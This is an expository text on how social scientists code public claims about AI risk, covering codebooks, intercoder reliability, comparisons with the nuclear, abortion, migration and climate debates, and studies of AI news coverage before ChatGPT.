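# Who makes public claims about AI risk, how they frame them and whom they address

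## How a public claim about AI risk is taken apart and coded

A public claim about artificial intelligence (AI) risk is a spoken, written or staged act in which an identifiable person or organisation says what is wrong with AI or what someone should do about it. Company heads make such claims in interviews, scientists in open letters, trade unions at rallies and ministers in bills. Many concern jobs, privacy or faked images. Others are existential-risk claims, which hold that AI could kill all humans or permanently end human control of the future. Social scientists study these claims by content analysis. They write a codebook, a list of questions with fixed answers and rules for hard cases, and trained readers, called coders, answer those questions about every text in a sample. Researchers can then count who speaks, what they warn of and whom they ask to act.

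The theory behind this comes from the sociology of social problems. Spector and Kitsuse (1973), in *Social Problems: A Re-Formulation*, defined a social problem as a process in which people assert grievances and make claims, and so define some "putative condition" as a problem. By this definition, a condition becomes a social problem when enough people complain about it, whether or not it exists, so a river can be poisonous for decades without becoming one. In their account, groups first assert that a condition exists and is offensive, then an official agency responds, and later groups renew their claims. Schneider (2018), in *Spector and Kitsuse’s ‘Radical’ Theory of Social Problems, Forty Years On*, finds the idea still radical compared with most of what sociologists write about social problems. The theory suits existential risk fairly well, since nobody can inspect a future catastrophe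 but anyone can read what people say about it.

Ruud Koopmans and Paul Statham introduced political claims analysis, a method for counting public claims, in a 1999 article in the journal *Mobilization*. It combines two older traditions, which *LOCALMULTIDEM and MDE Discursive Political Opportunities (WP1)* (Castelli Gattinara, Cinalli and colleagues, 2015), a codebook for newspapers in nine European cities, describes. Protest-event analysts counted marches and riots as a measure of challenge to the political system, which left out acts such as a minister's press conference. Discourse analysts studied the meanings that movements gave to their causes, but with less quantitative rigour. Political claims analysis covers every kind of public act, from a press release to arson, by every kind of actor, including governments.

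*Codebook for the Content Analysis of Political Claims-Making*, by Koopmans, Statham and colleagues, models its data file on the grammar of a sentence: who, how, at whom, what, to whom. In one example, the Turkish Community (who) issues a statement (how) asking the government (at whom) to introduce Turkish as a second foreign language in schools (what), for the benefit of pupils of Turkish origin (to whom). Only the "how" and the "to whom" are required. When someone sets fire to a centre for asylum seekers, coders may not know the culprit or any demand, but they can still record the event in a row of the file because they know the act and the target.

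Later codebooks keep this structure and add to it. Each row then has a claimant, a form (the kind of act, such as an interview, a bill or a protest), an addressee (whom the claimant calls on to act, criticises or supports), an issue, one or more frames, and an object (the codebooks' term for the group whose interests the claim affects). If a government decides to deport refugees, the refugees are the object even though they gain nothing. Giugni (2004), in *The Contentious Politics of Unemployment in Europe*, therefore has coders score each claim +1 if it would improve the position of the unemployed and of workers, −1 if it would worsen it, and 0 if it is neutral. The beneficiary, in whose name or interest the claimant speaks, is roughly an object that the claim would help.

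### Three claims in one newspaper paragraph

Take the following paragraph, which no newspaper printed:

> The head of the AI company Norvane told a conference in Leeds on Tuesday that machines more capable than people could arrive within years and that humanity might lose control of them. Outside, 300 call-centre workers marched with their union, which accused Norvane of talking about the end of the world while its software took their jobs. The union called on the government to pay for retraining. The technology minister, who wants Britain to lead in AI, announced a bill that would require developers to test their most powerful models before release, so that families and firms could trust them. Norvane's shares closed 3 per cent lower.

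In the data file each claim fills one row. Turned on its side, the file might look like this:

| Column | Company head | Union | Minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Company | Trade union | Government |
| Form | Speech | Demonstration | Proposal of new legislation |
| Addressee called on to act | None | Government | AI developers |
| Actor criticised | None | Norvane | None |
| Issue | Control of advanced AI | Job losses and retraining | Testing before release |
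| What AI means | Threat to humanity | Threat to jobs | Something people cannot yet trust |
| What should be done | Nothing stated | Train, at public expense | Regulate |
| Beneficiary | Humanity? | Call-centre workers | Families and firms |

Some parts of the paragraph are left out of the table. The share price is a fact reported by the journalist and involves no demand. The minister's wish to lead in AI is also left out, because Castelli Gattinara and colleagues accept "said", "demanded" or "voted" as evidence of a claim but not "want" or "oppose", which describe a state of mind. If the minister had *said* that Britain should lead, it would count. Other researchers are less strict. In a model annotation from *Analysis of Political Debates through Newspaper Reports*, Lapesa, Blessing and colleagues (2020) take a sentence in which the German government "intends" to halve pension entitlements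 for the unemployed and code it as support for cuts.

The union both marched and made a statement. These codebooks give a protest priority over the words that go with it, so the form is coded as a demonstration. The union also has two targets, since it asks the government to act and criticises Norvane. Giugni records the actor asked to act and the actor criticised in separate columns. Koopmans and colleagues do the same, but they also build a broader "addressee" column that uses the criticised actor only when nobody has received a demand. For the union's claim, that column lists the government and omits Norvane. A researcher who relies on it to report that most claims about AI address the state may therefore miss a good deal of criticism of companies.

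Coders would hesitate over the addressee of the minister's claim. Koopmans and colleagues point out that state actors often need no addressee, since they can decide a matter themselves. But a bill binds developers only if parliament passes it, so there is a case for coding either parliament or developers as the addressee.

The company head's remark is the hardest to code, first because it may not be a claim at all. Giugni counts only statements that imply some evaluation of policy, and this one is a forecast, so a strict coder would delete the row. EURYKA's *Codebook for the Political Claims Analysis* (2017), the manual of a nine-country project on young people in politics, is more lenient about factual statements when they come from an actor in the story and not from the journalist, although it still requires research findings to come with a policy recommendation. In a study of existential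 risk, the strict rule would keep extinction warnings that come with a demand and drop the rest, which would make the people who issue warnings seem more focused on policy than they are.

If the row is kept, its addressee is missing. Koopmans and colleagues leave such a cell empty, remarking that in a wider sense every speaker addresses the public. EURYKA's coders instead enter the implied addressee, judging by the kind of action or policy involved. A warning about loss of control could imply several addressees, since governments could regulate, rival companies could slow down, and Norvane could stop. Two sensible coders might well choose differently, and a study whose coders must choose will find more claims addressed to governments than one whose coders can leave the cell empty.

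The object of a claim is usually easy to code in research on migration, because the topic itself supplies the groups, but AI affects everybody. EURYKA has a rule that helps: if a debate starts from the problem of one group but the policy will affect all young people, coders enter the larger category. By analogy, the company head's beneficiary is humanity, which includes the call-centre workers. One could object that the speaker only predicted what might happen to humanity and never claimed to speak for it. Archer's *Towards a Theory of Interest Claims in Constructing Social Problems* proposes the term "interest claims" for assertions about what is advantageous to some actor, and by that test the head's sentence is at best an implicit interest claim. If half the rows are coded "humanity", the column also separates claims very little, because a company that warns of extinction gets the same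 entry as a critic of that company who does the same.

Coders can need a rule even for classifying the claimant. In an example from Koopmans and colleagues, the same politician is coded as government when the newspaper writes "Chancellor Schröder", as legislature when it writes "member of the Bundestag", and as a party when it writes "party chairman". Similarly, the code for a scientist who holds a university chair and a post in an AI company would depend on which role the journalist mentioned.

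Few studies code every part of a claim. Castelli Gattinara and colleagues took their London data from an earlier project with a somewhat different coding scheme, so they have no data on object actors or criticised actors for London, though they do for other cities.

### Standing, frames and discourse networks

The completed claimant column measures what Myra Marx Ferree and her co-authors call standing in their comparison of abortion coverage in Germany and the United States. A group has standing when journalists report it as a speaker, not when others merely talk about it. In the Leeds story, the company, the union and the minister have standing, but the families and firms the minister invokes do not.

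A frame is an interpretation, offered to an audience, of what the problem is, who or what causes it and what should happen next. In 1993, Robert Entman defined framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them salient to promote a particular view of the problem, its cause, its morality or its remedy. In their work on social movements, David Snow and Robert Benford separated diagnosis from prognosis and added a third task, motivating people to take part. The codebooks keep the first two. Giugni's diagnostic frames are causes of unemployment, including technological ones such as mechanisation, and the prognostic frames are solutions, sorted by whether they require state involvement.

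A list of causes is too narrow for AI, since people disagree first about what the technology is. The diagnostic frame therefore covers what AI means, for instance a threat or an opportunity, and the response frame covers what should be done, for instance regulate, invest, train or compensate. Coding the two separately is useful because someone who calls AI a threat may want a ban, or may want public money for a national champion before a rival country builds one.

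Coders tend to read more into a text than it contains. If they know that Norvane's head called for licensing last month, they will be tempted to enter "regulate" for Tuesday's claim even though it doesn't mention regulation. EURYKA's coders may record a frame only when the claimant states it explicitly or gives enough information to identify it, and they must copy out the passage that expresses it. This rule leaves many cells empty, but coders invent fewer frames.

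Coded claims can also be turned into a network. Leifeld, in *Discourse Network Analysis*, reduces each statement to an actor, a concept, agreement or disagreement with that concept, and a date. Two actors have a tie in a "congruence network" when they take the same side on the same concept, and the weight of the tie is the number of concept-and-side pairs they share. In a "conflict network", the weight is the number of concepts on which they take opposite sides. Suppose that in the week after the Leeds conference the union, the minister and the company head all support testing before release. The union and the minister also support a public retraining fund, which the company head rejects. The union and the minister then have a congruence tie of 2, while the head has a congruence tie of 1 and a conflict tie of 1 with each of them. If the researcher had recorded topics without sides, all three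 pairs would share two topics and look equally close.

Leifeld's working definition of a coalition is a group of actors with dense ties. He defines a frame as a cluster of concepts that the same actors use together, so researchers find frames in the data after coding. The number of camps they find can depend on what they code. Coding justifications for or against a single measure tends to produce two camps by design, while coding many policy instruments leaves room for more. The basic version of discourse network analysis also doesn't record the addressee, which Leifeld treats as an extra variable for researchers who want to do political claims analysis. A discourse network can therefore show that two actors agree on testing without showing who each of them wants to do the testing.

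### Articles, claims and speeches

The choice of coding unit can change a result more than any of the categories in the codebook. If ten newspaper articles each contain ten claims, one of which warns of extinction, a researcher who codes articles will correctly report that 100 per cent of them mention extinction, while one who codes claims will correctly report that 10 per cent do.

Lapesa and colleagues' annotators marked 1,815 passages in 959 articles from one newspaper, *taz*, on the German migration debate of 2015. These passages yielded 2,274 claims, because one passage can contain several. Lapesa and colleagues also give an example about nuclear power, a sentence in which the Social Democrats and the Greens demanded that the government withdraw an extension for nuclear plants and that the seven oldest plants close. In a discourse network, this sentence makes four ties, because each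 party is linked to each demand. In Giugni's file, it would be one claim with two claimants and two issues.

Giugni counts statements as a single claim only if they share a time, place and aim. Actors who speak on the same day in the same place and seem to act together therefore make one claim, while an actor who repeats the same sentence on two days makes two. An open letter with a thousand signatures would presumably count once, and Giugni's form has room to name three of the signatories. A company head who gives the same warning to five newspapers on five successive days would count five times. Claim totals therefore measure public activity and are a poor guide to how many people hold a view.

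Coders of parliamentary debates must also choose a unit of analysis. If they code each speech, they know for certain who made it and when, but a long speech on AI may contain one sentence on extinction and forty on broadband, and a yes-or-no code for extinction would treat it the same as a speech entirely about extinction. If they code each claim, as Giugni defines it, they record ten members who make compatible points in one debate as a single row.

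EURYKA's teams sampled 500 claims in each country, 100 from each of five newspapers. Because the totals are equal by design, readers can compare claimants' shares across countries but not the amount of debate in each.

### Agreement on rare frames

Researchers test a codebook by having coders apply it independently to the same texts. This measures intercoder reliability, the extent to which the coders agree beyond what chance would produce. Researchers disagree about how to correct for chance, and the choice of method matters for existential-risk claims.

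Let two coders read 100 statements. Both mark 2 as existential-risk claims, both reject 92, and they split on 6, three each way. They agree on 94 per cent. Each coder has used the code 5 times and withheld it 95 times. Jacob Cohen's kappa takes these rates as given and asks how often the coders would coincide if each scattered codes at random: 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905. Kappa is the agreement beyond that, divided by the most there could be:

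(0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.035 / 0.095 = 0.37

Robert Brennan and Dale Prediger proposed a different baseline. They assume that someone guessing between two categories would be right half the time, regardless of how often each category is used. Their coefficient for the same 100 statements is (0.94 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.88, which a research team would consider good, though it would consider the earlier coefficient poor.

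The Brennan and Prediger coefficient of 0.88 comes almost entirely from the 92 statements that neither coder thought were about extinction. Of the 8 that at least one coder marked, they agreed on 2. Kappa, at 0.37, is therefore the better measure of how well they agreed on whether a statement is an existential-risk claim, though it is unstable. If one coder changed a single "no" to a "yes" to match the other, kappa would rise from 0.37 to 0.52, while Brennan and Prediger's coefficient would rise only from 0.88 to 0.90. A test sample of 100 is too small for a frame this rare. The remedy is to test more statements likely to contain it and to report agreement for each frame separately, because an average over twenty frames, most of them absent from most texts, hides the low agreement on this one.

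In the example, both coders would report that 5 per cent of statements concern existential risk, so that figure looks reliable. But their lists of who made those statements, with five entries each, have only two entries in common. A trend line for a rare frame can therefore be reliable even when a table of who uses it is not.

Actors are hard to code too. Hohenwalde, Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues, in *ChatGPT's potential for quantitative content analysis*, had 20 trained coders sort 163 mentions of people in German science news into social groups. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that works with any number of coders, was 0.63, which they call rather low. Coders confused researchers with science administrators and medical experts. Merging the three groups into a single category, "science", raised alpha to 0.77, good enough for tentative conclusions, but the coding no longer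 distinguished between them. Coders also misclassified some researchers who worked for firms such as Bayer or BASF, which matters for the AI debate because many of the scientists in it work for companies.

Language models now do much of this coding, and researchers usually score them against a set of texts that people have coded by hand. Precision is the share of the model's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, so it is low if either is low. If 50 of 1,000 statements are existential-risk claims and a model flags 80 statements, 40 of them correctly, its precision is 0.50, its recall 0.80 and its F1 about 0.62. It classifies 950 of the 1,000 statements correctly, but so does a model that never flags anything and therefore has a recall of zero. Accuracy is thus nearly useless for a rare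 frame. Despite its decent recall, the first model would also put the share of existential-risk claims at 8 per cent instead of 5.

A model can code claims consistently and still get them wrong. Hohenwalde and colleagues found that a model gave highly reliable answers when they repeated the task, even across release versions, but that giving it a codebook written for people did not work well enough. They got acceptable results by first extracting the names with other software and then using a prompt tuned to the task. Their models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, are long out of date, so the size of the errors will not carry over to current models, but the results will still need checking. Angst, Müller and Walker (2025), in *Automated extraction of discourse networks from large volumes of media data*, processed nearly two million Swiss newspaper articles and still regard careful hand-coded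 test sets as necessary. They found that pooling results over longer periods recovers the basic structure of a debate well, because actors repeat themselves and scattered mistakes average out. This works only if the mistakes don't lean in one direction. A model that codes every mention of "existential" as a warning of extinction will be wrong the same way every month. Pooling also helps less with a frame that appears only a few times a month, because there is little repetition to average over.

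### Motives, truth and audiences

Even perfect coding would not settle the union's accusation against Norvane. The company head may be frightened, may want customers to think the product is powerful, or both, and the claim would be coded the same way in each case. The codebooks define a claim as a "strategic" act, but that is an assumption about public speech in general. Evidence of motive has to come from elsewhere, such as internal documents or a comparison of what people say in public with what they do.

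Coding a claim as "threat to humanity" does not mean judging whether the threat is real. Spector and Kitsuse deliberately set that question aside. A count of existential-risk claims can rise because the danger has grown, because a company has released a product, or because journalists have started calling different people. One reason Leifeld gives for ignoring how often an actor repeats a point is that reporters decide how often to ask.

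The file also has no data on how readers responded. Lapesa and colleagues note that newspaper debate does not represent the positions of the general population, though it is a central source of information for decision-makers. Only a survey or an experiment could show whether the Leeds story alarmed anyone or led any call-centre worker to retrain.

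## What coders found in earlier disputes over nuclear power, biotechnology, migration and climate

A count of who warns about AI means little without a comparison. If company heads made a third of the claims in a year's newspapers, we would need data from earlier disputes to judge whether that share was unusual for a new technology and whether it was likely to last. Researchers have coded disputes over nuclear power, abortion, migration, biotechnology and climate change, but they did not all record the same information, so the comparisons are often rough.

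### Nuclear power

In *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), Gamson and Modigliani traced the American debate over nuclear power from 1945 onwards in television news, news magazines, editorial cartoons and opinion columns. They sorted it into "packages", their word for a frame together with the images, slogans and arguments that usually go with it.

| Package | Central idea | Usual position on nuclear power |
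|---|---|---|
| Progress | Society should commit itself to technology and growth | For |
| Energy independence | Nuclear power frees the country from foreign oil | For |
| Devil's bargain | Plentiful power now, a terrible price later | Torn |
| Runaway | People have made something they can no longer control | Against, or resigned |
| Public accountability | The companies in charge answer to nobody and hide the dangers | Against |
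| Not cost-effective | The plants cost more than they are worth | Against |
| Soft paths | A society should choose smaller, less wasteful sources of energy | Against |

Gamson and Modigliani's "runaway" package comes closest to a warning that humanity will lose control of AI. Like the company head's remark in the Leeds story, it lacks a remedy, since someone who thinks the technology is already out of control may have none to propose. The union's complaint about Norvane is closer to their "public accountability" package. Gamson and Modigliani counted packages, so their results show how common an idea was but much less about who put it forward.

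For two decades, the framing of nuclear power as progress had hardly any competition. Del Pero (2015) notes in *‘We Are All Harrisburg’* that it appealed to both left and right. Even the radical Students for a Democratic Society looked forward in 1962 to small communities running on nuclear energy. American utilities committed to buying 68 reactors between 1966 and 1968, compared with 22 between 1955 and 1965.

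In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Matthew Nisbet, in Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, describes a shift after the accident from a "progress" frame to "public accountability" and "runaway" frames. Evidence from before 1979 makes it doubtful that the accident caused the shift. *Two Paradigmatic Waves of Public Discourse on Nuclear Waste* dates the break in American discussion of nuclear waste to 1969, a decade before the accident. Voters in Eugene, Oregon, delayed a proposed plant in 1970, and by 1974 the Sierra Club, a moderate environmental organisation, wanted a moratorium.

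*From Hiroshima to Three-Mile-Island* applies a version of Gamson and Modigliani's method to the opponents' rhetoric over 34 years and identifies four packages: Pandora's box, mirage, devil's bargain and a second mirage. The study's periods begin and end at important nuclear events, and a researcher who divides history this way will tend to find that the packages change at those events. This weakens what otherwise looks like better evidence that events drive frames.

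The Fermi reactor near Detroit partly melted down in 1966 without starting a national argument. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that some early accidents killed people, whereas Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths. But by the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, reporters could turn to organised opponents who had their argument ready. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a company's attempt to hide it, had also opened less than two weeks earlier.

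According to the same essay, support for building more plants fell from about 60 per cent to about 45 immediately after the accident, while opposition rose from about 30 to about 45. The share with no opinion fell from over 20 per cent to under 10. The three "before" figures add up to more than 100 per cent, so they cannot all come from the same answers to one question, and the size of the change is less certain than its direction.

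### Abortion in Germany and the United States

The most careful comparison of standing concerns the dispute over abortion. Ferree (2003), in *Resonance and Radicalism*, draws on 2,618 articles that the *New York Times*, the *Los Angeles Times*, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* published between 1970 and 1994. For every speaker, coders recorded gender, party, organisation, position on abortion restrictions and the arguments used, but not whom the speaker addressed. A speaker is a person or organisation that a single article quotes or paraphrases, so a bishop who appears in ten articles counts as ten speakers.

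| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| All speakers | 4,762 | 3,737 |
| Speakers with a codable argument | 3,593 (75%) | 2,267 (61%) |
| Of these, for abortion rights | 1,791 (50%) | 836 (37%) |
| Of these, neutral | 469 (13%) | 293 (13%) |
| Of these, against (by subtraction) | 1,333 (37%) | 1,138 (50%) |

The balance of views was nearly reversed between the two countries. Among speakers who offered an argument, half of the Americans supported abortion rights, while half of the Germans opposed them. German newspapers also more often cited speakers who gave no argument. That could be because politicians appear in the news for announcing a vote or a bill as well as for defending it, though the totals alone are not enough to establish this.

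In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) conclude from research on the abortion debate and later work that parties dominate German public debates. They expect state actors to have less standing in the United States, Britain and Switzerland, and associations, companies, movements and individuals to have more.

One reason for the parties' position in the abortion debate is that the German parliament repeatedly had to write the law. It legalised early abortion in 1974, but the constitutional court overturned the law in 1975. Unification reopened the question because East Germany had allowed abortion in the first trimester since 1972. Parliament passed a new law in 1992, and the court sent that back to parliament too. In the United States, the Supreme Court had settled the main principle in 1973. Ferree adds that West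 German feminist groups deferred to women in parliament, who built a cross-party coalition for the 1992 law. Some of what the newspapers recorded as party speech was therefore also feminist speech, which a single column for "type of actor" would hide.

Ferree, Gamson and colleagues argue in *Standing*, a chapter of their 2002 book on the same abortion debates, that journalists' customary ways of gathering news also make some speakers highly visible, whatever their preparation or motivation. A reporter with a deadline, for example, knows where to find a party spokesman. The pattern also appears in debates on other subjects. When Leifeld mapped the German pension debate of early 2000 as a discourse network, government actors and parties were at the centre.

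Even speakers who had a voice in the debate could make some arguments more effectively than others. Ferree separates arguments for individual rights against the state from arguments for protecting people at risk, and codes whether each is specifically about women. Feminists in both countries had used both kinds. The mainstream feminist case in the American press was about privacy and choice, which matched the Supreme Court's reasoning, while in the German press it was about protection, which matched the constitutional court's view of what the state owes women. Ferree also interviewed spokespeople for 14 American and 11 German organisations, read their documents, and found arguments that the mainstream of each movement had pushed aside. A frame that is rare in newspapers may therefore have many supporters who cannot get it printed or who have decided that it would hurt their cause.

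In the book's *Representing Different Constituencies*, Ferree and colleagues also examine who makes claims on behalf of three constituencies, including women, and how successfully.

### Migration and other cross-border issues

Koopmans and Statham compared Britain and Germany in the 1990s and found that the law shaped how migrants identified themselves when making public claims. Migrants in Britain mostly spoke as racial or religious minorities, about their treatment in Britain. In Germany they more often spoke as Turks or Kurds, and often about politics in the countries they had left. Koopmans and Statham attributed the difference to citizenship, which most of Britain's postwar immigrants had, while Germany still classed most of its postwar immigrants as foreigners.

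A later project applied the method to migration, trade, climate change, human rights and regional integration in Germany, Poland, Turkey, Mexico and the United States. In *The political sociology of cosmopolitanism and communitarianism*, De Wilde, Koopmans and Zürn call their version "representative claims analysis", because a claimant often claims to represent somebody. Coding the same issues in every country helps to locate the cause of a pattern. If trade unions sound protective on trade in all five countries, the cause probably lies in unions or in trade, whereas a pattern found in only one country probably has a cause specific to that country.

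*Cosmopolitanism and Communitarianism* (Koopmans and Zürn) defines the two ends of the project's main scale. Cosmopolitans want open borders, universal norms and authority above the state, while communitarians defend closed borders, cultural particularity and national sovereignty. Two hybrid positions cover people who accept some parts of a position and reject others. *Who Are the Cosmopolitans and the Communitarians?* (de Wilde, Koopmans and colleagues, 2019) compares claimants on this scale across issues, countries and levels of government.

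A claim's place on such a scale depends largely on its addressee and its beneficiary. A call for the United Nations to protect refugees and a call for a government to protect its own workers may both be press statements that describe a threat, but they differ in whom the claimant asks to act and on whose behalf.

### Biotechnology and nanotechnology

Scientists have often had a strong voice in coverage of new technologies before those technologies became controversial. Citing earlier research, Zai and colleagues report that scientists had high standing in the nanotechnology debate. They also report mostly favourable coverage of less controversial technologies such as nanotechnology, especially those with no known major accidents.

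A technology may receive favorable coverage because nothing has gone wrong, or because it is still mostly in laboratories, where little can go wrong and scientists are the natural people to ask. The lack of an accident may therefore not explain the coverage. Genetically modified (GM) crops are a better test of whether controversy requires an accident, since they became controversial in many countries without anything resembling Three Mile Island.

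*Comparative analysis of media coverage concerning the social implications* covers GM and two other life sciences in the Japanese press from 1991 to 2020. Its results concern the seven frames in its coding scheme, not the standing of speakers. "Instrumental science", which presents research as useful, was the most frequent frame for all three fields. "Governance" overtook it in GM coverage from 1997 to 2005 and again from 2010 to 2013, but never did so for the other two fields. GM coverage also had the highest frequency of "risky science". Questions about rules can therefore become prominent in the news without a disaster, and later recede.

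### Climate change

Scientists were also the main early voices on climate change, but here they were warning of a danger. Trumbo (1996), in *Constructing climate change*, coded a decade of coverage in five national American newspapers for the sources quoted and the frames used. Scientists tended to appear with frames about problems and causes, and politicians and special interests with frames about judgments and remedies. As the issue became more political, scientists declined as news sources.

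These two findings are connected. If scientists mostly diagnose the problem and politicians mostly propose responses, a change in who speaks changes the mix of frames even when nobody has changed their mind. A researcher who coded frames but not claimants would see coverage of causes decline and might wrongly infer that scientists had stopped talking about them.

A group's share of quotations can also fall without its numbers falling. Suppose newspapers quote 60 scientists and 20 politicians in one year, and 90 scientists and 210 politicians five years later. The scientists' share falls from 75 to 30 per cent, even though newspapers quote 50 per cent more of them.

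Researchers disagree about when climate coverage shifted from citing mainly scientists to citing mainly politicians and interest groups. Corbett (2004) cites earlier work by Wilkins that found the shift had happened by 1990. Sedona Chinn, Sol Hart and Stuart Soroka place the crossover in the 2000s, according to the University of Michigan's *Polarization of climate change news is no hoax* (2020). They searched about 62,000 articles published in 11 American newspapers between 1985 and 2017 for mentions of scientists, Republicans and Democrats.

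Much of the gap probably comes from what the studies counted. Wilkins counted interest groups together with politicians, which makes an early crossover more likely. Chinn and colleagues counted mentions, which does not measure standing in the strict sense, but their data had the advantage of covering three decades. They could also show that the words around the two parties' names grew more distinct over that period, which is evidence that coverage became more polarised and not only more political.

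### Expectations for a new technology

Given this record, one would expect scientists and the technology's promoters to speak first, and mostly favourably. In the case of nuclear power, a government agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, was responsible for both promoting the industry and keeping the public safe from it. Climate change shows, however, that the early prominence of scientists does not guarantee optimism. The expectation is weaker still for AI, because some of the scientists who warn about the technology also build it. Journalists may also play a larger part, since Zai and colleagues note that they have more influence when events drive a debate than when an election or a parliamentary timetable does.

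Political parties are likely to enter the debate once there is something for a parliament to decide, and to do so earlier and more prominently in Germany than in the United States. Scientists will then probably make up a smaller share of speakers, and remedies will get more discussion. The parties may not divide over the issue immediately. Women from several German parties wrote an abortion bill together, and the language around the two main US parties on climate diverged over decades.

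An accident should bring a burst of attention and help whichever critical frame already has advocates, but it is a poor predictor of what happens next in any particular country. According to the Three Mile Island essay, drawing on work by Koopmans and Jan Willem Duyvendak, public reactions to the 1986 Chernobyl disaster differed across Europe in ways unrelated to the harm each country suffered. Nuclear power was about equally popular in Germany and France, but the anti-nuclear movement largely succeeded in Germany, where the Greens took up its cause, and failed in France, where no party backed it.

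The effect of an accident on public support also depends on the technology. *Influence of climate change and accidents on perception differs among energy technologies* measured how much support on social media fell after incidents reported in the news. Half of the nuclear incidents produced a visible drop, compared with 31 per cent of hydroelectric incidents, and deadly coal and gas incidents often produced none. For AI, the comparison can only be with failures short of extinction, which people may or may not take as a sign of larger ones.

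A frame that prevails in a dispute can later lose support. After the Fukushima meltdowns in 2011, Germany moved to give up nuclear power, judging it not worth the risk. By 2026, Chancellor Friedrich Merz was calling that retreat a "serious strategic mistake" (Ainsworth, 2026, *Risk to Reward*), and governments were again presenting reactors as an answer to climate change and insecure energy supplies.

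## News coverage of AI before ChatGPT

Newspapers had been covering AI for decades when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use, on 30 November 2022. Coverage had grown quickly since about 2010 and was mostly favourable. Companies supplied much of the news and many of the quotations. Newspapers also printed warnings about human extinction, but these were rare and came largely from a few famous people.

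### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

The longest record of this coverage comes from one newspaper. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Fast and Horvitz searched the more than 3 million articles the *New York Times* published between January 1986 and May 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers read each paragraph, judged how optimistic or pessimistic it was about AI, and marked which hopes and concerns from a fixed list it expressed.

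Coverage declined after 1987, when enthusiasm for the field collapsed. It reached its lowest point in 1995 and began rising sharply in late 2009. Over the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. Complaints that AI was progressing too slowly peaked in 1988. By the end of the period, the share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control of AI had more than tripled since the 1980s, and fear for jobs had also risen sharply.

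The tripling is based on little data. The workers flagged loss of control only 231 times in thirty years, and a paragraph counted as flagged if a single worker ticked it. Fast and Horvitz checked that rule on another concern, military uses of AI, and found that 81 per cent of the flagged paragraphs expressed it. Requiring two ticks out of three would have removed the false positives but lost 41 per cent of the true cases. If loss of control had a similar error rate, about 44 of the 231 flags were wrong. Such errors could produce a rise by themselves only if the workers made more of them on recent paragraphs than on old ones. Fast and Horvitz also found a similar rise in Reddit comments between 2010 and 2015, so the direction of the change is probably right.

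"Loss of control" was also a wider category than existential risk. Claims that superhuman machines would replace or kill people were counted separately, as a negative "singularity". A 2009 article counted under "loss of control" described computer scientists debating limits on research that might lead people to lose control of systems that did anything from fighting wars to chatting with customers on the phone. Horvitz had co-chaired the panel where those scientists met, but the data don't show this. The workers didn't record who was speaking or who the speaker wanted to take action, so the rise may have come from scientists, film critics or the paper's own columnists.

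### Companies and their scientists

The best early evidence on who speaks in AI coverage comes from *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 factsheet by Brennen, Nielsen and Philip Howard for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, which examined eight months of coverage in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60 per cent of articles were about industry announcements, initiatives or new products, including running shoes and sex robots. Industry supplied 33 per cent of the sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers, compared with 17 per cent from universities. Industry sources outnumbered government ones by about six to one. Right-leaning outlets put more emphasis on economics and geopolitics, and left-leaning ones on ethics, including discrimination and privacy.

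Brennen and Nielsen conclude that the coverage presented AI as a private commercial matter and played down what governments could do about it. Their reading seems fair, since a reporter covering a product launch has little reason to ask what parliament should do.

The figure of 33 per cent is a share of individual sources. *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, the Reuters Institute's press release for the factsheet, gives it as a third of articles. These are different quantities because one article can quote several people. The press release also reports that 12 per cent of articles referred to Elon Musk, but this doesn't show how often reporters quoted him, or on what.

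Most news mentions of leading AI academics went to the minority with ties to companies. Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, listed the 150 most cited AI scholars with university addresses in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States, and counted how often 114 news outlets had mentioned each one in connection with AI since 1980. The 49 scholars with ties to a company, 16 per cent of the total, received 64.8 per cent of the mentions but only 18.3 per cent of the academic citations. The ten most mentioned scholars accounted for 77 per cent of mentions in Britain and 70 per cent in the United States, while more than half of the scholars on each list had no mentions.

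The statistical model estimates that a company tie is associated with 34.6 times as many mentions in Britain and 20.6 times as many in the United States, with a wide margin of error. Simple averages from the same data give about 8.5 times as many in Britain and 11 times as many in the United States. The model adjusts for factors such as citations and career length, but the averages are probably safer to quote.

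Industry ties may not be the reason some researchers get more coverage. Companies had been hiring prominent researchers, so some may have been well known before they had those ties, as Brennen and colleagues acknowledge. Journalists also told them that they return to people who speak well, and some admitted reusing quotations from other outlets' stories, so a scholar who appears in one article is likely to appear in several more. Company press offices add to this. One British technology journalist estimated receiving at least one email about AI every day.

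These ties make it harder to separate the 33 per cent of sources from industry from the 17 per cent from universities. In Britain, scholars with company ties received 56.6 per cent of the mentions. If the same split held for all academic sources, people with company ties would account for nearly 10 of the 17 percentage points, raising industry's total to about 43 per cent. That estimate is probably too high, because companies recruit from the top of the profession. But coders who classify all these people as "science" will understate how much of the debate came from people with a stake in the industry.

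### Data risks and existential risk

Risk was a growing part of news coverage of AI. For *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, Nguyen and Hekman (2022) collected 3,098 articles published by the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo* between January 2010 and May 2021. They used software to sort the articles by vocabulary into 14 groups, which they treat as frames. The group about governance grew from 2 articles in 2012 to 84 in 2019, and the tone of coverage became more critical over the decade. They also searched for words that signal four "data risks" and found at least one in just over half of the articles. Biased data and discrimination came up in 931 articles, surveillance in 756, cyber-crime and cyber-war in 621, and misinformation in 279.

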